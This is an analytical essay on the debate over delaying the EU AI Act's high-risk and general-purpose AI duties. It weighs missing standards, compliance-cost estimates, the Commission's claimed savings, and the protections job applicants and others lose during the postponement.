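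Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, tested how far a provider can get by assessing its own system. They rebuilt an emotion-recognition program from an art installation in which the film changes with the viewer's facial expression. Emotion recognition is one of the uses listed in Annex III. They assessed the program against a catalogue of criteria from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. Their first version failed, partly because its data included too little information about people's race and age to test whether the program treated groups fairly. After they changed the data and improved the model, the program met the criteria for reliability and fairness, the two of the catalogue's six areas that they examined.

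A provider can find and fix serious faults without a harmonised standard, but it cannot be sure that an authority will accept the result. Autischer and colleagues conclude that such catalogues help companies prepare but cannot replace the standards. Some companies had also obtained certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but the Commission had already reviewed that standard and found it unsuitable for the Act's quality-management requirement because its aims and concept of risk differ from the Act's.

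The lack of assurance most affects small companies and providers of biometric systems. The biometric providers cannot assess their own products until a standard exists. Providers of most other Annex III systems could have complied in August 2026, but doing so would have been expensive and uncertain.

The Commission also had a way to reduce the uncertainty without moving the dates. When standards are late or inadequate, Article 41 lets it adopt "common specifications", technical rules that give the same presumption of conformity. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission wrote that it was not planning any but could issue guidance to fill the gaps. Writing common specifications would also have taken time and scarce expertise. The signatories could still have asked for them, but their letter mentions only a pause.

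### The dispute over who caused the delay

The 43 civil-society organisations and nine individuals who signed EDRi's letter of 9 July opposed a pause. They called it "especially regrettable" that parts of industry were using the late standards to justify a delay, and wrote that industry was mainly responsible for making the standards late.

Their letter cites Corporate Europe Observatory's investigation. CEN and CENELEC do not publish the names of their experts, so the Observatory searched online, mostly on LinkedIn, and found 143 people who said they took part in JTC 21. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the group. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the committee. One anonymous expert recalled people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and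 turned out to have the same line manager.

In January 2025 the Commission acknowledged to the Observatory that most participants in the committee came from industry. But after the Observatory complained to the Ombudsman, the Commission cited a questionnaire among the committee's experts, launched by JTC 21's inclusiveness group in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half. Both counts are weak evidence, because people who advertise their committee work on LinkedIn may not be typical, and the same is true of people who answer a questionnaire on inclusiveness. The Commission admits it has no official figures.

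Even a clear industry majority would not prove that industry caused the delay. The Observatory's main complaint was that companies were pushing for weak standards, not that they were slowing the work. Weak drafts could still cause delay, because the Commission will not cite a standard that is too vague to test a product against. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, told the Observatory that many participants preferred standards based on "best practice rather than enforceable requirements". When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, one of the main problems it found was their level of detail. Companies that argued for looser texts may therefore have delayed the committee, but the Observatory does not show that they did so deliberately, or how long any such delay lasted.

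The delays also have more ordinary explanations. In their September presentation, the standards bodies cited technical complexity, the time needed to reach consensus, and the many experts who had never drafted a standard. Commission officials told the committee in November 2025 that the delays were largely due to a shortage of technical expertise. The Commission is also partly to blame, because it did not update its request to match the final Act until eleven months after the Act was published.

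Industry's best answer is that if the committee lacked expertise, removing company experts would probably have delayed the standards further. The Commission defended the companies' role to the Ombudsman, saying that the work needs people with technical knowledge of AI and that companies are the main users of the standards. It rejected the Observatory's proposal to apply the conflict-of-interest rules used for the Commission's own expert groups, because those rules would exclude anyone whose company provides AI systems. Small businesses can add that one of their own organisations, Small Business Standards, leads the working group that produced the first finished standard.

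The claim that industry was "mainly responsible" is unproven on the available evidence, and it is too broad to apply to the letter's signatories as a group. The Observatory found two Philips representatives on the committee, but a start-up that sells learning software had little influence over the drafting and would have faced the same missing standards.

### A narrower request from small companies

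The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of small technology firms, asked for a more targeted delay. In *Help Europe Lead in AI*, an open letter to von der Leyen and Virkkunen, it proposed postponing enforcement of the high-risk rules only. The delay would last until at least August 2027, or until six months after the standards, guidance and regulatory sandboxes were ready, whichever was later. In a regulatory sandbox, companies test AI systems under an authority's supervision.

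Unlike the chief executives, the Alliance gave figures. It wrote that only eight of the 27 member states had named market surveillance authorities and only one had a working sandbox. It also counted 15 published standards out of 45 that the Act supposedly required. But the Commission had asked for standards on ten subjects, and none of the resulting standards had been published yet, so the 15 must be supporting documents that do not give a presumption of conformity.

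The Alliance's request was narrower in scope than the chief executives', but its pause could have lasted longer. The minimum was one year instead of two, but there was no maximum, and "all relevant standards" had to be ready, so one late standard could have delayed the high-risk rules indefinitely. Most of the standards were still unfinished in October 2026, so the condition could have remained unmet in August 2028, when a two-year pause would have ended. An open-ended condition would also have worsened the problem that Poland's Standerski had warned about, because it would have given any company that disliked the rules a reason to draft standards slowly.

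In autumn 2025, the Commission invited comments on its plans to simplify digital rules. Small and medium-sized companies asked for more support tools, guidance and simpler compliance rather than legal changes, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the Parliament (Niestadt, 2026).

### The Code of Practice and the GPAI duties

The Alliance did not ask to delay the GPAI duties. The main reason to delay them disappeared when the Code of Practice came out, a week after the chief executives' letter and about three weeks before the duties applied. Thirteen independent experts drafted the code with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, according to *No ‘Stop the Clock’ For the EU AI Act* (2025), a client note from the law firm King & Spalding.

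The Code turns the Act's brief duties into specific tasks. Its transparency chapter includes a form on which a provider records how it trained a model, what data it used and how much energy the training took. The copyright chapter commits providers to respect paywalls and give rights holders a way to complain. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. On 18 July the Commission added guidelines on points such as when changing an existing model makes a company a provider itself.

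Three weeks is very little time to put all this into practice, and the signatories could fairly blame the Commission for that. But the first year carried no fines and the document was ten weeks late, so a two-year pause would have been excessive.

The Code has weaker legal status than a harmonised standard, which slightly strengthens the case for a pause. Only a harmonised standard can create a rebuttable presumption of conformity, although King & Spalding told clients, apparently in error, that signing the Code would do so. But waiting for standards would not have been practical. As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for GPAI models, so a pause that depended on them would have had no foreseeable end.

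Mistral signed the Code before the duties began to apply, as did OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, while Meta refused. Black Forest Labs and ElevenLabs, the other two companies behind the letter known mainly for their own generative models, were not on the Commission's 1 August list of signatories. Most of the companies behind the letter had no reason to sign, since the Code is for companies that provide models.

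Mistral signed the Code within a month of asking for a two-year pause. It may still have found the duties burdensome, and it could reasonably have preferred a pause and signed once the Commission had refused one.

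## Checking the claims about cost and competitiveness

The chief executives wrote that EU rules endangered the growth of European AI companies and the use of AI in other industries, but they did not estimate the harm. Published estimates of a provider's compliance costs for one high-risk product range from €10,000 to €400,000. Most of the gap comes from the cost of a quality management system, which some companies already have and others would have to build.

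### The cost of one system

When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that a provider would spend at most about €10,000 on a high-risk system, including about €8,000 for documentation, record-keeping and information for users. Some providers would pay another €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), published with the proposed amendment, repeats these estimates but limits them to companies that "follow standard business procedures". In it, the Commission conceded that there were "no reliable calculations" of compliance costs, since most of the rules did not apply yet. It also expected costs to rise significantly if harmonised standards were missing. Niestadt reports that, according to the same document, several of the compliance costs estimated in 2021 could be higher.

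The €10,000 figure excludes the cost of a quality management system, the written procedures a company uses to control how it designs, tests and monitors its products. WIRED's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), excerpted on the website of ITIF, a Washington think tank, reports that Commission staff said including it would be "misleading" because most companies making AI systems already had one. That assumption is fair for the maker of the surgical device, since medical-device law already requires such a system, but poor for a young firm that sells CV-screening software.

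The Commission's estimates for companies without an existing quality management system come from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which it ordered from a team led by the Brussels think tank CEPS. Setting up such a system would cost €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it would cost €71,400 a year, according to a summary by CEPS (2021). For a firm with 50 employees and one product, Renda and colleagues put the total for the first year at €216,000 to €319,000.

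The €400,000 figure comes from the Center for Data Innovation, an ITIF-affiliated think tank, which wrote in 2021 that a small business could expect to pay up to that much in compliance costs for one high-risk product. CEPS objected that its own estimates were lower, that only a company without a quality management system would pay the full amount, and that compliance would cost less for later products. An EU official told Tech Monitor that the €400,000 was one expert's maximum for companies of 100 employees, based on the medical-device sector.

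People have continued to cite the figure after these corrections. Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, gave the cost of a quality management system as "at least €400,000", although that was the estimated maximum. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) still cites the €400,000, along with another estimate from 2021 that compliance could make up as much as 17% of a system's total cost.

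Voss had a better point about wages. The Commission's calculation used a rate of €32 an hour, which industry had called too low in 2020, and the developers and compliance staff who do this work are expensive. In 2025 Commission staff used €40 an hour to estimate the cost of registering a system. If the €10,000 were all labour, that rate would raise it to €12,500.

*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026), an article on a trade news site, gives a newer range of €23,850 to €40,400 per system. Mills credits the Commission but names no document, and the range does not appear in the AI Act chapter of the Commission's 2025 staff paper. Mills says the range covers the added cost for high-risk systems already subject to product-safety and quality-management rules, and that other systems cost more. If so, it could apply to the surgical device but not to the CV tool. Without a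 traceable source, the range is too weak to replace the older estimates.

The German AI Association, which signed the chief executives' letter, published a higher estimate in 2025. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, a Parliament Magazine article that argues for postponement, cites the estimate as €300,000 a year, with more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. Providers of most Annex III systems may assess their own products, so the Act would not require them to buy certification.

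### A small firm and a large one

To see the effect of the quality management system, suppose a start-up has one high-risk product and a large company has twenty. Each product has a one-time cost of €10,000, no outside body has to verify it, and a new quality management system costs what CEPS estimated. The large company needs only one such system for all its products. This assumption is somewhat generous to the large company, whose procedures would probably cost more than a start-up's.

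| Company | Already has a quality management system | Has to build one |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up, one product | €10,000 | €203,000–340,000 |
| Large company, twenty products | €200,000 | €393,000–530,000 |
| Large company, per product | €10,000 | €19,650–26,500 |

The start-up pays 10 to 13 times as much per product if both have to build the system, and 20 to 34 times as much if only the start-up has to. The signatories' claim about cost is therefore most plausible for small software firms entering a regulated field for the first time, and much less plausible for Airbus or Philips.

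A two-year pause would help the start-up, but less than the table suggests, because the company would still have to build its quality management system later. At an interest rate of 5%, postponing the €340,000 set-up cost by two years is worth about €32,000. The company would also avoid two years of upkeep, saving €142,800. A competitor that had already paid to set up its system would gain much less.

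Simpler requirements could save the start-up more. The Act as adopted allowed only microenterprises, the smallest companies, to use a simplified quality management system, and the Commission proposed to extend this to all small and medium-sized firms. Its staff expected about 7,000 more companies to benefit but did not estimate how much they would save. The official savings therefore exclude the change that most directly affects the largest cost in the example.

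### How many companies face these costs

The total cost of the Act depends on how many systems count as high-risk. In 2021 the Commission expected 5–15% of AI applications to qualify. It estimated the combined cost to providers at €100 million to €500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification.

The Center for Data Innovation started from the same impact assessment and estimated costs of €10.9 billion a year by 2025, or €31 billion over five years. The Parliament Magazine put the €31 billion total in its headline. The €10.9 billion yearly figure is 18 to 55 times the Commission's, partly because the Center's author, Ben Mueller, included quality management systems. Mueller told WIRED that the debate depended on what share of systems would be high-risk. The forecast also assumed that companies would bear these costs by 2025, but the high-risk rules did not yet apply then.

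The best evidence on the high-risk share comes from the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a 2026 study paid for by the Bavarian digital ministry. The researchers collected descriptions of 2,451 AI uses from the public materials of 628 German start-ups. A language model sorted the uses into the Act's categories, and legal experts reviewed the results. Of the 559 start-ups they could classify, 142 (25.4%) had at least one high-risk use. Another 26.3% faced only transparency duties, and 48.3% had no significant duties. High-risk start-ups were particularly common in health, transport and personnel software.

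The Institute's conclusion that the share "significantly exceeds" the Commission's assumption rests on comparing two different measures. The Commission estimated a share of applications, while the Institute counted companies and classified each by its riskiest use. The 142 start-ups account for at least 142 high-risk uses, or about 6% of the 2,451. The true share may be much higher, but the published numbers do not show that it is above 15%. The researchers also did not check whether any system qualified for the exemption for narrow tasks, and any exempt systems would lower the count.

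Their result still matters for judging the Act's effect on start-ups. If a quarter of start-ups have a high-risk product, many small companies may need a quality management system, and many would have had to comply in August 2026 without standards. The Institute recommends a delay for this reason, and it also recommends delaying the transparency duties.

The researchers also looked for signs that investors were avoiding high-risk companies and found none. High-risk start-ups had raised €7.2 million on average, compared with €5.7 million for low-risk ones. But the funding data date from July 2024, the month before the Act entered into force, so they cannot show how investors reacted to the law, let alone what a pause would have changed.

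### What the Commission expected to save

In November 2025 the Commission estimated that its amendment would save businesses up to €429.5 million a year, mostly through two changes.

| Change | Estimated saving per year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the duty to train staff in AI | €222.75 million | 52–76% |
| Later dates for the high-risk rules | €68–204 million | 23–47% |
| Lighter rules for companies just above the SME size limit | €2.5 million | About 1% |
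| No registration of exempted systems | €0.15 million | Under 0.1% |
| Total | €293.5–429.5 million | |

The largest saving came from the training duty and was unrelated to the pause, since that duty had applied since February 2025, before the chief executives wrote. The estimate is also rough. Commission staff assumed that the duty cost an average company up to €1,000 a year beyond the training it would have given anyway, and multiplied this by the 222,750 companies with ten or more employees that use AI. They chose the €1,000 themselves because the companies they had surveyed reported higher costs but were unusually large.

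The saving from the later dates is easy to misread. It does not represent the whole cost of complying with the high-risk rules for a year. The Commission's staff counted only the extra cost of complying without harmonised standards, which they put at 34%. They applied this percentage to the 2021 totals:

0.34 × (€100 million to €500 million + €100 million) = €68 million to €204 million

The 34% comes from a survey of companies that had volunteered to follow parts of the Act early. A fifth of the respondents expected costs to rise by more than 80% without standards, 13% expected 50–80%, and 27% expected 20–50%. The remaining 40% gave no figure. The average is 34% only if those 40% are counted as expecting no increase. Leaving them out raises the average to about 57%, and the saving to between €113 million and €340 million. Neither average is reliable, since the percentages imply that at most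 18 companies gave a figure.

The Commission misleadingly lists this saving as recurring. The extra cost exists only while standards are missing, so a delay of a year or more does not keep saving it every year afterwards. The delay also saves nothing if the standards are still missing on the new dates. The remaining compliance costs are mostly postponed, although companies avoid any upkeep they would have paid for during the delay. Commission staff were right to leave the postponed costs out of the savings.

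In the example above, the 34% comes to €3,400 for a start-up that already has a quality management system and €68,000 for a large company with twenty products. If missing standards raised the cost of a new quality management system by the same percentage, the start-up that had to build one would avoid €69,000 to €116,000, a substantial saving for a small firm. A pause could make that saving possible, unlike simply lowering the fines. A shorter delay would also do so if the standards arrived in time.

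### No separate impact assessment

The Commission published these estimates in a staff paper and did not carry out a separate impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were "technical in nature". Niestadt notes that the Commission's own guidance requires an assessment when a proposal is likely to have a major impact or when there is a choice between policy options. An agreement between the EU institutions also generally calls for one for initiatives in the Commission's work programme, which included the simplification package. In September 2025 Parliament had asked for an assessment of every legislative proposal.

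The critics have the stronger argument about the delay. The Commission could have chosen fixed dates, as CCIA Europe wanted, or let the rules apply a year after the standards were ready, as two telecoms associations proposed. These options would have had different costs, and the staff paper does not compare them. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, also disputed that the changes were merely targeted, citing the delay among other things.

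The consultations were also short. The survey behind the 34% ran for two weeks and the general call for evidence for four. In *A Digital Omnibus*, a study for a Parliament committee, Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė (2026) recommended that legislators demand clearer evidence for each major amendment, including savings by type of company. Such a breakdown would have helped to test the signatories' claims, because a single total does not show how savings differ between a start-up and a bank.

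An impact assessment might have supported the delay. The Commission had good evidence that standards were late, and a fuller study could have shown that complying without them would cost more than its staff assumed. The Commission would also have had to weigh that cost against the protection people would lose during the delay. The staff paper calls the delay to that protection "proportionate" without estimating how much protection would be lost.

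### What companies told the Commission

The Commission ran five consultations in 2025 that covered companies' difficulties with the Act. Its staff paper gives percentages for the three below. Participants in the other two, an open call for evidence and a round table, also named missing standards as a main problem.

| Consultation | Who answered | Difficulties named |
|---|---|---|
| Public consultation on AI strategy | About 80 companies that develop AI | Missing standards, guidance or other tools: 77.5% |
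| AI Pact survey, September | 44 companies that had pledged to follow parts of the Act early | Ambiguous rules and lack of guidance: 75%; late standards: 52.5% |
| Panel of small and medium-sized firms, September–October | SMEs in the Commission's panel | Unclear scope and rules: 30%; access to standards and guidance: 18%; limited resources: 12% |

Companies complained mainly that they did not know what the Act required. This complaint supports the signatories' argument about timing better than their argument about competitiveness. In the panel of small firms, only 12% named limited resources and 8% named bureaucracy or duplication. They might have named costs more often if they had already been paying them.

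The wording also limits what the answers can show about a pause. The staff paper uses the 77.5% as evidence of concern about the timetable, but those companies chose an answer about missing standards, guidance and tools. A company that chose it could have wanted more guidance, a delay or both. In the AI Pact survey, 72% said the most helpful measure would be a single website for guidance and compliance tools, and the Commission has since launched one.

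The AI Pact companies were also unusual because they had volunteered to prepare early and almost half had more than 750 employees. They therefore probably know more about costs than most companies do, but their answers are a poor guide to the position of a ten-person start-up.

*Simplifying European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), a study published by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, gives a more favourable picture of the law. Its interviewees were broadly positive about the Act, and companies said that a single European framework created common standards and a level playing field and strengthened public trust. A company can support the Act and still want more time to comply, and some had trouble getting the information they needed to do so, particularly when they built high-risk systems on open-source models. The interviewees were anonymous, so it is hard to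 tell how typical they are, but their answers fit the consultations.

The German AI Association (KIBV) took roughly this position on the amendment. It described the plan to make the start of the high-risk rules conditional as one of several "meaningful steps" (KIBV, 2026). Eight months earlier, it had asked for a fixed two-year pause.

### Whether the Act holds European companies back

A law can be expensive without putting European companies at a disadvantage, because foreign companies that sell in the EU must follow it too. Nagrath (2026), of ITIF, argues in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* that American companies bear most of the burden. Nagrath cites counts of 40 notable American models and 3 European ones in 2024. Of the 12 developers that have probably passed the Act's computing threshold for systemic risk, seven are American and one is European. American chatbots receive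 more than 95% of European chatbot traffic.

These numbers are persuasive for GPAI models. A pause on the GPAI duties would have helped Mistral, but also a larger number of its American rivals. Nagrath's case is weaker for high-risk systems, which she describes as largely American-built. Her evidence is that several European police forces use Palantir's software and that 13 of 20 leading suppliers of health-care AI in a market report were American. Some of those suppliers, such as Nvidia and Amazon Web Services, mainly sell infrastructure, and selling chips or cloud computing does not make a company the provider of every system that runs on them. The appliedAI study, which included 142 German start-ups, suggests that many European companies would be providers too.

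European companies could still be worse off for two reasons. Many are smaller than their American competitors, so the fixed cost of a quality management system takes a larger share of their revenue. They also tend to start in their home market, while an American company can grow at home and enter the EU once it can afford to comply. The first problem comes from size, so it applies equally to a small American company selling in Europe. A pause would ease both problems for only two years.

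The gap in AI models also has other causes. It was already wide in 2024, before the GPAI duties applied, although companies may have been reacting to rules they expected. According to the appliedAI Institute for Europe, the OECD found that German AI start-ups have less access to venture capital, technical talent and computing power than their competitors, especially those in the United States. Delaying the high-risk rules would not provide any of these, except perhaps by slightly reassuring investors.

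The best-known case against Europe's regulatory burden is the 2024 report on competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank. The report argues that the accumulation of rules hurts EU companies. As Niestadt summarises it, each additional layer raises compliance costs and makes it harder for new companies to enter a market, which lowers the productivity of whole sectors. Draghi wanted the EU to simplify its laws and give small and medium-sized companies special consideration. A year later, he called for a pause on some of the rules for high-risk AI systems.

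The AI Act's overlap with the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, is one example. The European AI Forum, which also signed the letter, complained that a start-up must label AI-generated content and disclose its chatbot under the AI Act, give users information under the GDPR and ask for consent under the EU's ePrivacy rules. The result is repetitive notices and higher costs. Businesses also asked for guidance on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together in the Commission's consultations.

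Draghi's argument therefore supports the signatories' call for simplification more than their call for a pause. If the AI Act and the GDPR impose overlapping duties in 2026, they will still do so in 2028 unless someone changes them. Roland Busch of Siemens had raised a similar objection to a pause. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who considers the high-risk requirements excessive, made this criticism of the amendment that eventually passed. Raposo wrote that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and that Brussels had only bought more time.

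Academic research on how the Act affects innovation is mixed. Niestadt cites Luca Holst and colleagues, who found that some transparency requirements may affect innovation and asked for clearer definitions, including of "transparency". Karin Väyrynen and colleagues argue that the Act sets "guardrails, not barriers". They say it could encourage trustworthy systems, increase public trust and give companies enough legal clarity to innovate with more confidence.

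Such work can show how the Act might help or hinder companies, but it cannot yet measure the effect of high-risk rules that have not begun to apply. Väyrynen's argument also supports the original timetable less than it may seem to. Companies gain confidence from legal clarity only if they can tell what the law requires, and in July 2025 most providers of high-risk systems were still waiting for the standards that would set this out.

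## Counting what a delay costs the people the rules protect

Delaying the high-risk rules also harms the people they protect, such as job applicants, borrowers and patients. With no official estimate of that harm, critics of a pause argued from law and examples.

### The letter of 9 July 2025

Six days after the chief executives' letter, 43 organisations and nine individuals asked the Commission not to pause the Act, in a letter published by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups. The signatories included the consumer organisation BEUC, Amnesty International, the European Disability Forum and legal scholars such as Mireille Hildebrandt and Karen Yeung. They addressed the letter to Virkkunen, Séjourné and Dombrovskis, who had also received the chief executives' letter.

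The signatories wanted the Commission to enforce the Act in full, without changing its dates or text. If the Commission proposed changes to EU digital law, they wanted an impact assessment and a consultation open to everyone affected. The Advisory Forum, through which the Act gives civil society a formal say, did not yet exist, and they asked the AI Office to set it up.

They objected mainly that the EU would weaken fundamental rights without "credible evidence" that deregulation was necessary or effective. They pointed out that the Commission had recently withdrawn the AI Liability Directive, a proposal to harmonise liability rules for harm caused by AI. But their letter was as general as the chief executives'. They did not name a safeguard that a pause would postpone or describe anyone the pause would harm. They blamed industry for the delay in standards but did not explain how a provider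 should comply without them.

They also argued that reopening the Act would undermine legal certainty. Supporters of a delay claimed it would do the opposite. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) promised "immediate legal certainty" from a quick postponement. The debate itself created uncertainty. For a year after the two letters, providers could not be sure whether their high-risk duties would begin in August 2026, and the amendment entered into force only six days before those duties were due to start. The final law did give companies fixed dates, which has some value if legislators do not move them again.

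The signatories' third concern was precedent. They believed the EU's first "omnibus" had significantly weakened its corporate sustainability laws in the name of simplification, and they expected the same to happen to the AI Act. Their fear was reasonable, since the chief executives wanted a pause partly so that legislators could simplify the rules further. DIGITALEUROPE later asked legislators to pass the delay first and then examine whether the Act needed improvement. The precedent argument is weaker against a delay that leaves the duties intact, especially as the EU had already postponed the sustainability rules.

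### Objections to the delay itself

The objections became more specific as the Commission prepared its proposal. In October 2025 the German consumer federation vzbv (2025) rejected any stop-the-clock delay and instead asked for guidance, model clauses and practical tools for small companies.

BEUC's *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) argues that people cannot use their rights if they do not know AI is involved. Someone who does not know that an AI system assessed her loan application will not ask for an explanation or complain to an authority. BEUC opposed the delay. If there was one, it wanted the labelling duties and the right to an explanation to start on the original date, and any extension to be short, unconditional and non-renewable.

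The European Disability Forum's *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal* similarly says that during the delay, AI can still influence who gets a job, a university place or social benefits without the full protections of the Act. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of nine groups, adds that AI use in these fields is increasing, so each month of delay may affect more people than the last. The groups give the delay for Annex III systems as 15 months, but it is 16.

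The EU's data-protection authorities were less hostile. In January 2026 the EDPB, which represents the national authorities, and the EDPS, which supervises the EU's own institutions, supported simplifying the Act's implementation but asked for stronger safeguards (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). They conceded that some reasons for the delay "might be deemed at least partially objective", according to a text on the website of Romania's data-protection authority. They asked legislators to keep the original dates for duties that directly protect people, such as transparency, and to limit any delay to what was strictly necessary, as Inside Privacy's *European data protection authorities issue joint opinion* reports. Their position is more persuasive than a blanket refusal because they accept that only some duties depend on standards.

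### A job applicant in autumn 2026

Suppose a private company rejects an applicant in October 2026 because a screening tool, which went on sale that September, ranked her too low for an interview. The table shows her position under the original and amended dates.

| Safeguard | Original dates | Amended dates |
|---|---|---|
| Provider checks the tool's data for bias and documents the results | Applies | Does not apply |
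| Competent person at the employer oversees the tool | Applies | Does not apply |
| Employer tells her that it uses the tool | Applies | Does not apply |
| Employer explains the tool's role in the decision | Applies | Doubtful |
| Data-protection and equality law | Applies | Applies |

A demand for an explanation under Article 86 would probably fail, even though the right has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The legislators postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in another chapter. But the right covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the provision that classifies systems as high-risk is among those postponed. The exemption for existing systems, explained below, also covers employers.

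Other parts of the Act protect her in particular situations. The ban on emotion recognition in the workplace has applied since February 2025. According to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, the transparency rules took effect on schedule in August 2026, so if a chatbot interviews her, she must generally be able to tell that it is a machine. None of these rules requires the employer to tell her that software ranked her CV.

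Data-protection law gives her more. The amended Act leaves the GDPR in force, apart from special rules on matters such as using sensitive data to correct bias. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts significant decisions made by automated means alone. If such a decision is allowed because of a contract or her consent, she can demand human review and contest the result. In the SCHUFA case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient relies on it heavily. An employer therefore cannot safely avoid Article 22 by having a recruiter approve every ranking without reviewing it. But if the recruiter does reconsider the applications, Article 22 no longer helps the applicant.

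A separate Commission proposal may also change the GDPR. BEUC's *Digital Omnibus proposals keep protections under GDPR and uphold the AI Act* (2025) warns that the proposal would weaken data protection while the high-risk duties are still on hold. It was still under negotiation when the Council adopted the AI amendment in June 2026.

Equality law prohibits discrimination in hiring on grounds such as sex, ethnic origin, age and disability, whether a person or a program screens the applicants. If a rejected applicant can show facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. Those facts are hard to find. In the Meister case (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right under EU law to learn whether the employer hired someone else, although refusing to give any information can count against the employer. Bias tests and logs kept under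 the AI Act could have supplied some of the missing evidence.

She would have needed help to get them. Article 77 gives equality bodies access to documents that companies keep under the Act. As adopted, it let them ask the company directly, but they must now go through the market surveillance authority, and EDF fears that this will delay or filter their requests. The postponement of the high-risk duties matters more for this applicant, because until they apply, the provider has no obligation under the Act to create most of these documents, and neither route would yield much. Equality bodies keep any powers they have under other laws.

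Labour law varies by country, and the Act allows national laws and collective agreements that protect workers better (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). In Germany, an employer needs the works council's consent to its guidelines for selecting staff, including guidelines drawn up with AI. This requirement can improve the process for all applicants, but the right to give or refuse consent belongs to the works council, not the applicant.

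### Why some systems stay exempt

The example assumed that the tool was new. If the employer had bought one that went on sale in 2025, the original dates would not have protected the applicant either, because Article 111 exempts systems already on the market. Many tools in use in autumn 2026 were probably older, so the delay deprived fewer applicants of protection that autumn than its critics suggest.

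The cost grows over time because the amendment also moved the cut-off for this exemption. Under the original text, it was 2 August 2026 for every high-risk system. It is now the date on which the rules start for the type of system concerned, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains. The consequences differ by product:

| System | Original rule | Amended rule |
|---|---|---|
| CV tool first sold in 2025, never redesigned | Exempt | Exempt |
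| CV tool first sold in March 2027 | Covered from the start | Exempt until a significant change after 2 December 2027 |
| CV tool first sold in 2025, redesigned in March 2027 | Covered from the redesign | Exempt until another significant change after 2 December 2027 |
| Surgical device first sold in March 2027 | Covered from 2 August 2027 | Exempt until a significant change after 2 August 2028 |
| Tool for public authorities first sold in 2025 | Must comply by 2 August 2030 | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |

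For Annex III systems, the start date and the cut-off both moved by 16 months. For Annex I systems, the start date moved by 12 months but the cut-off moved by 24, so two more years' worth of new devices can qualify for the exemption.

The original text did not make clear whether the exemption covered only copies already sold or also later copies of the same product. Under recital 39 of the European Parliament and Council's amendment, it covers both. Once a provider has lawfully sold one unit, it may go on selling the same "type and model" as long as the design stays unchanged. A firm that sells its CV tool to a single employer in November 2027 could therefore sell it to thousands more in 2030 without meeting the high-risk requirements.

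Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, told Soares (2026) in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that systems such as hiring tools could stay outside the Act indefinitely. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory predicted that many high-risk systems "will never have to comply with the rules". Soares gives 31 December 2030 as the deadline for systems used by public authorities, but according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), that date applies to components of certain large EU databases.

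Most exempt software will probably not stay exempt permanently. If a company replaces the language model behind its CV tool in 2028, that may well count as a significant design change and end the exemption. It is unclear which changes count, because the original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", a test that refers back to the first conformity assessment, and an exempt tool has never had one. The exemption also gives providers a reason to avoid major improvements, including redesigns that would reduce bias. Systems that providers rarely redesign are more likely to stay exempt permanently.

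Critics also expect companies to rush risky systems onto the market before the cut-off. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, told Soares that the incentive was strongest for the riskiest systems because they carry the most obligations. The incentive is real, but the critics offered no evidence that companies had acted on it. Most companies want to launch quickly anyway. The original timetable created the same incentive before August 2026, and the amendment gave companies another 16 months to act on it.

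### Firms that had already prepared

BEUC argued that the amendment would also undermine the work of "responsible businesses" that had prepared on time. It did not give an amount, but CEPS estimated that maintaining a quality management system costs €71,400 a year. At that rate, a CV-software firm that had a system ready in August 2026 would spend about €95,000 on upkeep by December 2027, which a competitor that waited would avoid.

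The competitor could also sell its tool before December 2027 and not have to meet the high-risk rules until it significantly redesigns the tool, so the early firm's disadvantage could last for years. The early firm may still benefit from its investment, because some customers may prefer a tool that already meets the requirements, particularly public authorities, whose systems must comply by 2030. But a firm that prepared without standards may have to redo some of its work once they are published.

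Preparing early did not necessarily make companies oppose a delay, since about half of the AI Pact volunteers had complained that standards were late. A delay may do more damage to the next law, because companies that waited this time saved money.

### The reply from supporters of a delay

Supporters of the pause replied that rules protect nobody if companies cannot tell how to follow them and no authority can enforce them. DIGITALEUROPE (2026) called the delay urgent because the standards would not be ready. TIC Council, which represents certification companies and which BEUC lists among the pause's opponents, acknowledged part of the problem. Its head, Hanane Taidi, told Kroet that the system "cannot fully function" until governments appoint their authorities. Her admission is more credible because her members would earn money from checking AI systems.

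The reply is convincing for the technical requirements, because the original dates would have given the applicant less protection in practice than in law. Without a standard, the provider of the CV tool might have tested for bias in a way that an authority later rejected. In a country without a market surveillance authority, nobody would have enforced the high-risk rules on her behalf.

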